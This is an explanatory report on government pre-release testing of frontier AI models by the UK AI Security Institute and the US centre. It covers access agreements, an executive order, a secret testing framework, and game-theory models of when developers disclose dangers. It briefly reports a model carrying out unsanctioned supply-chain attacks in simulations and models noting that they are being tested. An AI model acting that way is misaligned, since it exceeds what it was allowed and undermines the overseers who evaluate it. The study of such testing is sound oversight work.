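# Repeated Dealings Between AI Developers and Government Testing Bodies: Disclosure or Capture?

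## Who tests AI models for governments, and why does the relationship repeat?

Since late 2023, a few companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have let government offices test new models before public release. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies take part voluntarily and repeat the process for each major release. The two best-documented offices are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names in three years (the US centre). Both depend on the companies for early access.

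A frontier AI developer is a company whose models are among the most generally capable. UKAuthority's *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute* describes frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In practice, the testers decide case by case which models qualify. The British testers wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024 that they chose systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Their rough guide was the computing power used in training, which they admitted could miss a risky system.

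### What testing is, and how it differs from a licence

A government testing body is a public office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Its staff ask the model expert-level questions in chemistry and biology, or have it act as an agent that tries to break into a computer system built for the test. In red teaming, specialists try to get past the safeguards that should make the model refuse harmful requests. In "uplift" studies, testers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In a 2024 account, UK AISI described this work in tiers. Automated testing and reporting took one to two weeks. Worrying results led to manual work, and the most serious cases led to studies lasting several weeks. Time is short before a release, and the institute listed being rigorous on tight timelines as one of its main difficulties.

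Testing of this kind produces a finding about what a model did under certain conditions. A licence, by contrast, gives permission, such as the permission a drug company needs before it may sell a medicine. An audit checks a firm's records or conduct against a written standard, and certification formally assures that a product meets one. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ruled out most of these roles at the start. The institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. A year later the testers added that their field was too young to support certification. The American agreements are voluntary too. A developer that receives a bad result can therefore repair the model, delay it or release it anyway, and the testers usually cannot stop the release.

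### The two institutions and their changing names

In its first months, the British office was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Its staff work in a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

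On 14 February 2025 the minister in charge, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* put weapons, cyberattacks and crime at the centre of the institute's work and dropped bias and freedom of speech. Kyle's written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented this as a better label for priorities the team had always had, which is only partly right. Dangerous weapons knowledge and hacking were priorities from the start, but so was bias, and the founding paper made "societal impacts" one of four areas for early tests.

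The American office dates from the same week as the British one. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute's first tasks included work on standards for "safety, security, and testing" and providing places where researchers could try out models.

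On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" passed off as national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI now tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and it must guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it represents abroad the same firms whose products it tests.

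The American body took its third name in autumn 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By 12 October UK AISI was calling its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's CAISSI page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

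### Which developers take part

An access agreement sets the terms on which a developer lets a testing body use its models, and is usually voluntary. The US centre signed its first two on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the centre had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to suit its new instructions.

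UK AISI deals with nearly the same companies as the American testers. The AI Security Institute's list of publications shows that it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. It described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, on the same day as the Americans did. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on work with the British and American testers together.

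### Why the same parties keep meeting

A round is one cycle of access, testing, private feedback and release. A developer and a testing body that finish one round can expect another within months, probably with each other, because there are so few of either. Five companies have announced agreements with the US centre, and the international network of testing institutes consists of nine countries and the European Union (AI Security Institute, 2026). Some members also test together, so a developer can deal with more than one at once. The British and American bodies jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later.

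Developers release new models in quick succession. UK AISI published results on OpenAI models in December 2024, spring 2026 and September 2026. It has also published results on Anthropic models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, including a single November 2025 post that covered three models, one of them a pre-release snapshot. These posts cover only part of the testing. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or more than one a month, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models.

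Test results also go out of date. The *Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Safeguards change quickly too. Of two models released six months apart, one had safeguards that took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other's. A reassuring result in spring is weak evidence about the model the same company will release in autumn. The British testers therefore called repeat evaluations "essential" for tracking abilities and safeguards over time.

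Experience from earlier rounds also gives both sides a reason to continue. Testers judge a new model against scores from older ones, and UK AISI reserved its more laborious tests for models that seemed to have surpassed the previous best. An office that has examined a company's last four models will probably evaluate the fifth better than a newcomer could, and the company does not have to explain its systems from scratch.

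The last reason is that UK AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Until then, the institute needs the companies' consent each time, and sometimes the US government's as well. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, but it withdrew the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

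### What each side gains

Governments mainly gain early knowledge of what new models can do. In 2023 most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and the British government observed that no outsider could verify the results. Access before release, or pre-deployment access, lets officials see a new ability while there is still time to prepare for it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings feed into policy decisions and talks with national security partners. NIST is also interested in how American AI compares with foreign competitors. Civil servants gain skills by working with the newest systems, and a government will need people with those skills if it later wants to regulate AI.

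The developer gets expert testing at public expense, including some it could not buy. Only governments can test with secret knowledge about weapons and hostile states, and the British institute began with priority access to a national supercomputer. Its testers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they have examined, and they share their findings so the companies can fix them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the American institute's "wide expertise" as a reason for working with it, in a statement carried by Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

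Outside testing also gives companies credibility, because a company has an obvious interest in declaring its own model safe and an outside tester does not. UK AISI has argued that this independence gives its evaluations legitimacy and supports public confidence. The benefit lasts only as long as people believe the testers are independent, so a far-sighted company has some reason not to pressure them too openly.

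Companies may also gain lighter regulation. This is harder to establish, though the timing is consistent with it. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements, California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI. In September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at the White House (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). Two weeks later, UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Voluntary testing gives companies a ready argument that a law is unnecessary, and both governments had their own reasons to welcome that argument, but none of this proves that companies submit to tests to avoid laws.

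Governments also want things from these companies that have nothing to do with testing. On the day Kyle renamed the British institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth, and said he hoped for more such deals with other leading firms. A separate unit of government handled the agreement, but a public quarrel over a test result could now put such deals at risk, as well as access to the next model.

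### Disclosure, capture and the central question

Private disclosure is information that a developer gives only to the testing body. For example, a company might warn UK AISI before a release that its own staff have prompted the model into helping with a cyberattack. Public disclosure is information that either the developer or the tester publishes. On 28 September 2026, for instance, UK AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.

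Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public body that oversees it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. A testing body would be captured if it habitually left dangerous abilities out of its reports to stay on good terms with developers. Capture can happen without bribery, and the officials may sincerely believe they are protecting a useful relationship. The term fits these testers even though they are not regulators, because the public relies on them for judgements it cannot make itself.

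The hard cases are findings that would embarrass the developer, delay the release or require costly repairs. If a company discovers such a problem a month before launch and keeps quiet, and the testers learn of it later, they will be suspicious at the next release, which is only months away. If the testers find the problem themselves and publish it in blunt terms, they may receive the next model late or have less time to study it. The prospect of dealing with each other again may therefore encourage the company to disclose problems and also discourage the testers from reporting them bluntly.

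## What do the access agreements require of each side?

The US government has said that its access agreements let testers use new models and provide for private feedback to the developer. Neither the official announcements nor the 2026 executive order on testing requires developers to report dangers their own staff have found, though the signed agreements may be stricter. Under the public terms, a developer that withholds such findings breaks no promise, so its reason to disclose them must come from elsewhere, such as its interest in later dealings with the testers.

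### Notice of a coming model

A round of testing starts when a developer tells the testers that a model is coming. The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered "major new models", but NIST's announcement did not define "major". The developer knows about a model before the testers do, so under such terms it largely decides which models are tested and when testing begins.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the government a larger part in that decision. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask officials whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides with the help of classified benchmark tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed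 out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify. To find out whether the review process applies, a company has to tell the government about its model first.

### What testers can see

What a tester can find out depends on the form of access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort access into three levels. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper covers private rather than government evaluators, but the technical levels are the same for both.

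With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer would, and receives only basic documentation. Such tests can show that a model will help with a dangerous task, but they are much weaker evidence that it will not, because testers can try only a limited number of inputs and their choice of inputs may bias the result.

Grey-box access lets testers see or change part of how the model works. They may see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues also put the raw chain of thought at this level. This is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Testers who read the full version can check, for example, whether the model wrote that it was probably in a test.

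White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), its training data and company documents such as internal test findings. The documents matter most for disclosure because they let a tester compare the company's own results with what it chose to mention. A tester who has only the interface can discover a danger but cannot tell whether the company already knew about it.

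Developers also "frequently" give the American centre models with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements. When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers can't tell whether it is able to unless they get past the refusal. Removing the safeguards lets them measure that ability directly, but they still need the ordinary version to learn how hard the safeguards are to break. The announcement does not mention weights, raw reasoning or internal documents, and the word "frequently" leaves room for a developer to withhold a model with weaker safeguards.

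### Why developers limit access

Every form of access carries some security risk. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the methods behind it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that stays open after it should have ended

Sharing a model has led to accidental exposure before. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

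Limiting testers to the ordinary interface does not remove the danger, because someone can still copy a model through distillation, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models. Hurel and colleagues therefore argue for protections that fit each kind of access, such as time limits and need-to-know rules, rather than blanket restrictions.

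The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could become a target for attackers. Developers therefore have sound reasons to refuse some of the government testers' requests, but a company with something to hide could give the same reasons.

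### Testing, feedback and repairs

The American announcements of 2024 and 2026 do not set a number of days for testing. The executive order sets a maximum, "up to 30 days", but no minimum. A month is enough for automated tests like UK AISI's, but it may be too short for one of the institute's longer studies followed by a repair and a retest.

In August 2026, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testing a nearly finished model shows more about what the public will get, but it leaves the company less time to fix problems, which are much harder to act on a week before launch than three months earlier.

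Private feedback follows the tests. In 2024 the US institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. The May 2026 announcement does not mention Britain, but it describes a wider group within the US government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, some of the work can happen in classified settings, and a group of specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. A company that reports a problem to the centre may therefore be reporting it to several agencies, including some with powers the centre lacks.

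The executive order is less generous to developers on this point. It provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which lets officials decide how much a company learns about the government's findings on its model. Officials have good security reasons for discretion when the tests are secret, but withholding findings can leave a developer unable to fix weaknesses it doesn't know about.

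The company decides whether to fix the problems that testing finds. In 2026 NIST called such fixes "voluntary product improvements", and neither of its announcements includes a duty to fix a problem or to submit the repaired model for another test.

### Release, publication and later tests

The company also decides when to release its model. The public American terms do not require a published report on the testing, and the Congressional Research Service found that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about it. The agreements evidently allowed publication, since the British and American institutes published results from their joint tests late that year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. Outsiders had been relying on a practice that the centre had made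 no public commitment to continue.

Both sets of American agreements allow testing to continue after release, which gives testers a second chance to catch what they missed or what the company left out. The executive order provides for access only before the model reaches its first outside users.

### How the American agreements changed

The US centre's 2024 and 2026 agreements work in much the same way but have rather different purposes. The August 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do. Their stated aim was joint research on how to evaluate a model's abilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. NIST said the work built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on earlier voluntary promises by developers.

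President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the partnerships continued. By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announced aims now included giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". NIST did not say which clauses had changed. The renegotiation shows that the government can reopen the terms when its priorities change, just as a company can decline to continue.

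### UK AISI's partnerships

The British arrangements are voluntary as well, so a company can end the relationship by not offering its next model. The work varies by partner. Microsoft described its partnership as an evaluation of "high-risk capabilities" and the safeguards around them, according to Burg's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. The memorandum with Google DeepMind concerns research.

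UK AISI has published more than its American counterpart in 2026, including findings unflattering to OpenAI, but its posts cover only part of its testing. Developers have sometimes given their own accounts of the same work, though outsiders who read both still see only what each side chose to release.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

The order puts the Treasury, the War Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the new review process. The Commerce Department, which houses the US centre, has only a consulting role. The officials in charge must create a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. On a plain reading, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not unusually good at hacking would fall outside the definition.

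They must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models before they "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". These partners are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government gets access before them, and the public may have to wait longer still. News reports often describe this, slightly inaccurately, as a review before public release. Developers and the government choose the partners together, which gives officials some influence over who gets the newest models first.

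The order, as published in the Federal Register, makes access subject to suitable rules that protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property, guard against hackers and insiders, and limit what officials may do with the material. It leaves the details open, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to study them carefully before taking part. That advice is sensible because the order's closing section denies that it creates "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural", that a party could enforce against the government. A company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order itself and would need a signed contract or some other law.

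Under the best-known clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may therefore release its model without the review. The Congressional Research Service noted that if major developers decline, the government may not see their models in time. Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure to reduce this risk somewhat, since a company that stays out while its competitors take part may look reckless.

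### The August 2026 framework

The order required the framework within 60 days, and the White House said in early August that it was ready. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

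Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might include open models later. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the 30-day review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it.

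Only participating companies were to receive the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The trusted partners were not named, and there was no indication of whether a foreign government could be one. This mattered to UK AISI because most of the models it tests come from American companies.

The order classifies the benchmarks but does not require secrecy for the framework. In August, Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, asked four agencies for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. When it sued on 1 September, the agencies had produced no records, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The memorandum cites an unnamed White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but saw no need to "broadcast" it to everyone.

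CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it, according to Semafor. No report of its publication seems to have appeared between then and early December. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company or an agency is keeping to the terms, and a company that breaks them risks its reputation mainly with the few parties that have read them.

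This document is easy to confuse with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House did publish. Six companies signed the accord, which contains voluntary commitments on safety practices, on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Unlike government testers, those auditors will work for the companies.

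### What follows an adverse finding

The table compares the public terms. Where an announcement has no rule, the signed agreement may still contain one.

| Arrangement | Who may withdraw | Who may publish | What is confidential | What follows an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements of August 2024 | No exit terms in the announcement; participation is voluntary | No provision for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service | No rule in the announcement | Testers suggest improvements; no announced duty to make them |
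| US agreements of May 2026 | No exit terms in the announcement; participation is voluntary | No rule in the announcement | Work in classified settings | Improvements are voluntary |
| UK AISI's partnerships | The company, by not offering its next model | Both sides have published accounts | Published posts cover only part of the testing | The company receives the findings and decides on release |
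| Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | The developer, since the framework is voluntary; a president can also revoke the order | No duty to publish in the order; the framework's own rule is not public | The benchmarks, by order; the framework and the partners' names, in practice | No licence requirement under the order; other legal powers remain |

The order's promise of no mandatory licensing applies only to "this section", and another section preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". On 12 June 2026, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its export authority against Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy, the bureau gave the company ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government then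 worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, as Forlini reported, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

The directive rested on export law, not an access agreement, but it changes what a developer risks by reporting bad news to the government. The testers cannot block a release, but they belong to the same department as an office that took two products off the market in an afternoon. This gives companies a reason to disclose less, and it makes a good relationship with the government more valuable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the August discussions who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In late June, OpenAI had agreed to limit its own forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted, after a government request but no public order.

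## When does repeated dealing make it pay to disclose?

Suppose that a few weeks before a release, a developer's staff discover that the new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers, but the government testers don't know. The public terms of the access agreements don't require the company to tell them, so a company that cares only about profit will weigh what it gains by keeping quiet against what it may lose in later dealings with them. Economists study such choices with repeated games, models in which the same parties face the same decision repeatedly and can react to what happened before.

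### The developer's condition

A first model has four quantities. The developer gains g now by hiding an adverse finding, because it avoids a delay, a repair or some embarrassment. The relationship with the testers is worth v to the developer in each round, through expert testing, credibility and goodwill in government. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. The testers discover the concealment with probability p, and if they do, they end the relationship for good.

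If the relationship continues, the next round is worth δv today, the one after it δ²v, and so on. This endless series adds up to δv/(1−δ). A developer that hides the finding puts the whole sum at risk but loses it only with probability p, so its expected loss is pδv/(1−δ). Honesty pays when the gain from hiding is no larger than that loss:

g ≤ pδv/(1−δ)

We only need to check whether a developer benefits from hiding one finding and then returning to honesty. If it doesn't, it won't benefit from hiding every finding either, because it faces the same comparison each time.

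Let g = 2 and v = 1, so hiding the problem is worth twice as much as one round of good relations. These numbers are illustrative.

| Discount factor δ | Chance of discovery p | Largest g at which honesty pays | Result when g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Honesty pays |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Hiding pays |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Hiding pays |

When δ is 0.9, the developer does better by disclosing only if the testers would discover concealment at least 22% of the time. If that probability, p, is 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.8. If the testers take three extra rounds to discover the concealment, the 4.5 in the first row falls to about 3.3.

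The probability p is lower than the chance that the testers find the danger, because testers who find it may be unable to tell whether the company already knew. p can therefore be low even when the tests are good, unless the testers see internal documents or a former employee talks.

### What lowers the discount factor

For a company that meets its testers every few months, δ depends more on the chance that there will be a next round than on impatience. Impatience hardly matters over so short a wait, since at an interest rate of 10% a year, a benefit four months away is still worth about 97% of its value today. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) makes the same point about a different business, in which operators run AI models for others and put down a deposit against cheating. There the daily δ was between 0.92 and 0.98, almost entirely because operators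 might leave. Impatience alone would have kept it above 0.9997.

On this reading, a δ of 0.6 means that the developer sees more than a one-in-three chance that the relationship will end before the next round, regardless of what it does. One obvious reason is a possible change of government. Suppose the developer comes to believe that each round brings a further 20% chance that politicians will close the testing body or turn it to other work. Then δ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and with p = 0.5 the largest g at which disclosing is the better choice drops from 4.5 to about 1.3, so the developer now hides the finding even though the tests are as good as before.

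A single election weakens the incentive to be honest less than constant upheaval does. If the 20% risk arises just once, the bound falls only to 3.6 and the developer still does better by being honest. The American partnerships survived the change of administration in January 2025, which should have reassured developers somewhat, but two name changes and a renegotiation since then suggest less stability. At δ = 0.9, more than half of the relationship's future value lies beyond the sixth round from now, so a developer that can't foresee what happens after the next election has much less to lose.

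### How rivals raise the gain from hiding

A month's delay does a company little harm when no competitor is close, but when a rival is about to launch something similar, the company may lose customers and investors, so g rises. In the first row of the table, raising g from 2 to 5 would be enough to make hiding worthwhile.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests this pressure in a game. In each round, an unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward, while a safe move took the player one step and cost 1. The prize in each round was 4, and the final prize was 100. After the fifth round, the game ended with probability 0.2 each time, so δ was 0.8. As the title indicates, players who fell behind turned to unsafe moves.

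The threat of later penalties may do little to deter a developer when the prize for winning is very large. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a team caught cutting corners loses its market income for several later rounds. When the race is short, lengthening this penalty changes nothing, because it doesn't affect who wins. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds that a disaster becomes more likely the more often the winner has skipped precautions. A developer that believes the next model will decide the market is in much the same position as a team in the short race, and may care little about its standing with the testers two years from now.

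But competition can also increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers firms that buy access to a model and build products on it. These firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. The developer generally invests more in safety when these firms compete with each other. The result assumes that the buyers are all alike, and it concerns competition among customers, whereas a launch race is between developers.

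### Promises that no court enforces

A relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. Testers who expect a developer to volunteer bad news that no clause requires it to disclose are relying on such a contract. Jonathan Levin worked out the general theory in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). Neither side can credibly promise to give up more today than the rest of the relationship is worth to it, which is a general form of the developer's condition. Levin also found that when the parties can pay each other after each round, the best contract can keep the same terms throughout. Testers and developers do not pay each other bonuses or fines, so they have to reward and punish by giving or withholding trust and access, and both sides lose something when they do.

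The condition also assumes that the testers know v. In practice the developer knows much better than they do how much it would lose without them. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2012) studied a relationship in which one side has private knowledge of its alternatives. If the informed side sets the terms, it gains by making its alternatives look poor, because the other side then believes larger promises, which the informed side can later break. If the other side sets the terms, the informed side exaggerates its alternatives to get a better deal. A developer could do both, stressing how much it depends on government expertise when it wants the testers' trust and mentioning private auditors when they ask to see its internal results.

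### When the evidence is unclear

The discussion so far covers only cases where the developer punished is guilty. In practice, guilt can be hard to establish. If a danger that the developer never disclosed comes to light after release, the developer's staff may have hidden it or missed it.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same difficulty in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. A member that sees the price fall can't tell whether a rival has secretly sold more or demand is weak. The members can still hold the cartel together by restricting output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they all compete hard for several periods before restricting output again. Some of these price wars follow weak demand, not cheating, but the members accept them because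 cheating would be safe if they never reacted to a low price.

Testers could copy the cartel and suspend a developer for a fixed number of rounds. At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, a developer that hides its finding gains 2 and can expect to lose 1.8 from a five-round suspension. With six rounds the expected loss rises to 2.1, so six is the shortest suspension that deters hiding.

False suspicion makes honesty harder to sustain. Let q be the chance, in any round, that the testers wrongly conclude that an honest developer hid something, and suppose that they then end the relationship for good. The condition becomes:

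g ≤ (p−q)δv/(1−δ(1−q))

Honesty now protects the developer less, and the future is worth less to it because it may lose the relationship even if it is honest. With q = 0.1 the bound is 1.9, so a developer that gains 2 by hiding a finding will hide it even under the threat of permanent exclusion, and a shorter suspension would deter it less. With q = 0.05 the bound rises to 2.8. A suspension of ten rounds is then just long enough to deter the developer, and it treats an unlucky honest company better than permanent exclusion does. Ten rounds is still several years of releases, and it is doubtful that testers would give up that many models, given their own incentives.

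### Enforcement that answers in kind

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, gave the official a choice as well. The agency can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter, and the firm can comply in good faith or evade. Scholz illustrated the outcomes with two California pollution cases, extended with hypothetical figures.

| Firm | Agency | Firm's yearly cost | Pollution cut per year |
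|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Flexible | $2 million | 100 tons |
| Evades | Flexible | $1 million | 50 tons |
| Evades | Strict | $3 million | 75 tons |
| Complies | Strict | $4 million | 125 tons |

If a firm and an agency meet only once, the firm saves money by evading whether or not the agency is strict, and the agency cuts more pollution by being strict whether or not the firm evades. They end up in a legal battle that leaves both worse off than cooperation would. In one of two real cases, the firm and the agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In the other, after years of litigation, the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as poorly as possible.

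An agency that deals with the same firm repeatedly can use tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, treats the firm strictly at the next meeting if the firm evades, and relaxes once the firm complies. Scholz described good enforcement as "at once vengeful and forgiving". In the table, evasion saves the firm $1 million now and costs it $1 million in each later year of strict treatment. If the agency always notices evasion, compliance pays whenever δ is at least 0.5. The developer's condition requires a δ of at least 0.8 when g = 2 and p = 0.5. The threshold is lower for Scholz's firm, partly because the agency never misses an evasion and partly because one year of strict treatment costs the firm as much as evasion saved it.

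Scholz's argument about hazards that no rule covers yet is the most relevant to AI testing. Firms are more likely to tell an agency about such a hazard if they expect help with it, and less likely if they expect a new rule enforced to the letter. But firms can also abuse an agency's trust. Many American workplace-safety inspectors recalled a firm that had exploited the relaxed inspections it earned through earlier cooperation. And after a well-publicised disaster, an agency under public pressure may crack down on every firm, even those with a history of honesty.

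AI testers have much weaker sanctions than Scholz's agencies. They can't fine a developer or require the equivalent of a pollution scrubber, but they can publish blunt findings, test harder next time, or speak to colleagues elsewhere in government who have legal powers.

### Enforcement that depends on a firm's record

The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the penalties a firm could expect were small compared with the cost of complying. Firms still complied much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

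Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe and test this mechanism in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The regulator sorts firms into two groups by their past record and subjects one group to more frequent inspections and heavier fines. Firms in the lenient group have a reason to comply beyond the small fine, because a violation can also move them to the strict group. Firms in the strict group comply partly to return to the lenient one. The regulator can therefore get a fair amount of compliance with few inspections. In the laboratory, people responded to the two groups less sharply than the theory predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning accounted for the difference.

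Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs. It need not hold when costs differ and only the firms know them, as is normal with AI developers. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the paradox, that the agency deliberately tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An outsider who sees only the tolerated violation could easily mistake this bargain for capture.

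UK AISI already saves its most laborious tests for the most capable models. If it sorted developers by their record of disclosure, those that had reported their own problems would get lighter rounds of testing, and those caught hiding something would get longer ones. In a voluntary scheme, though, the stricter testing can't be so unpleasant that developers would do better to leave.

### Why silence can count as bad news

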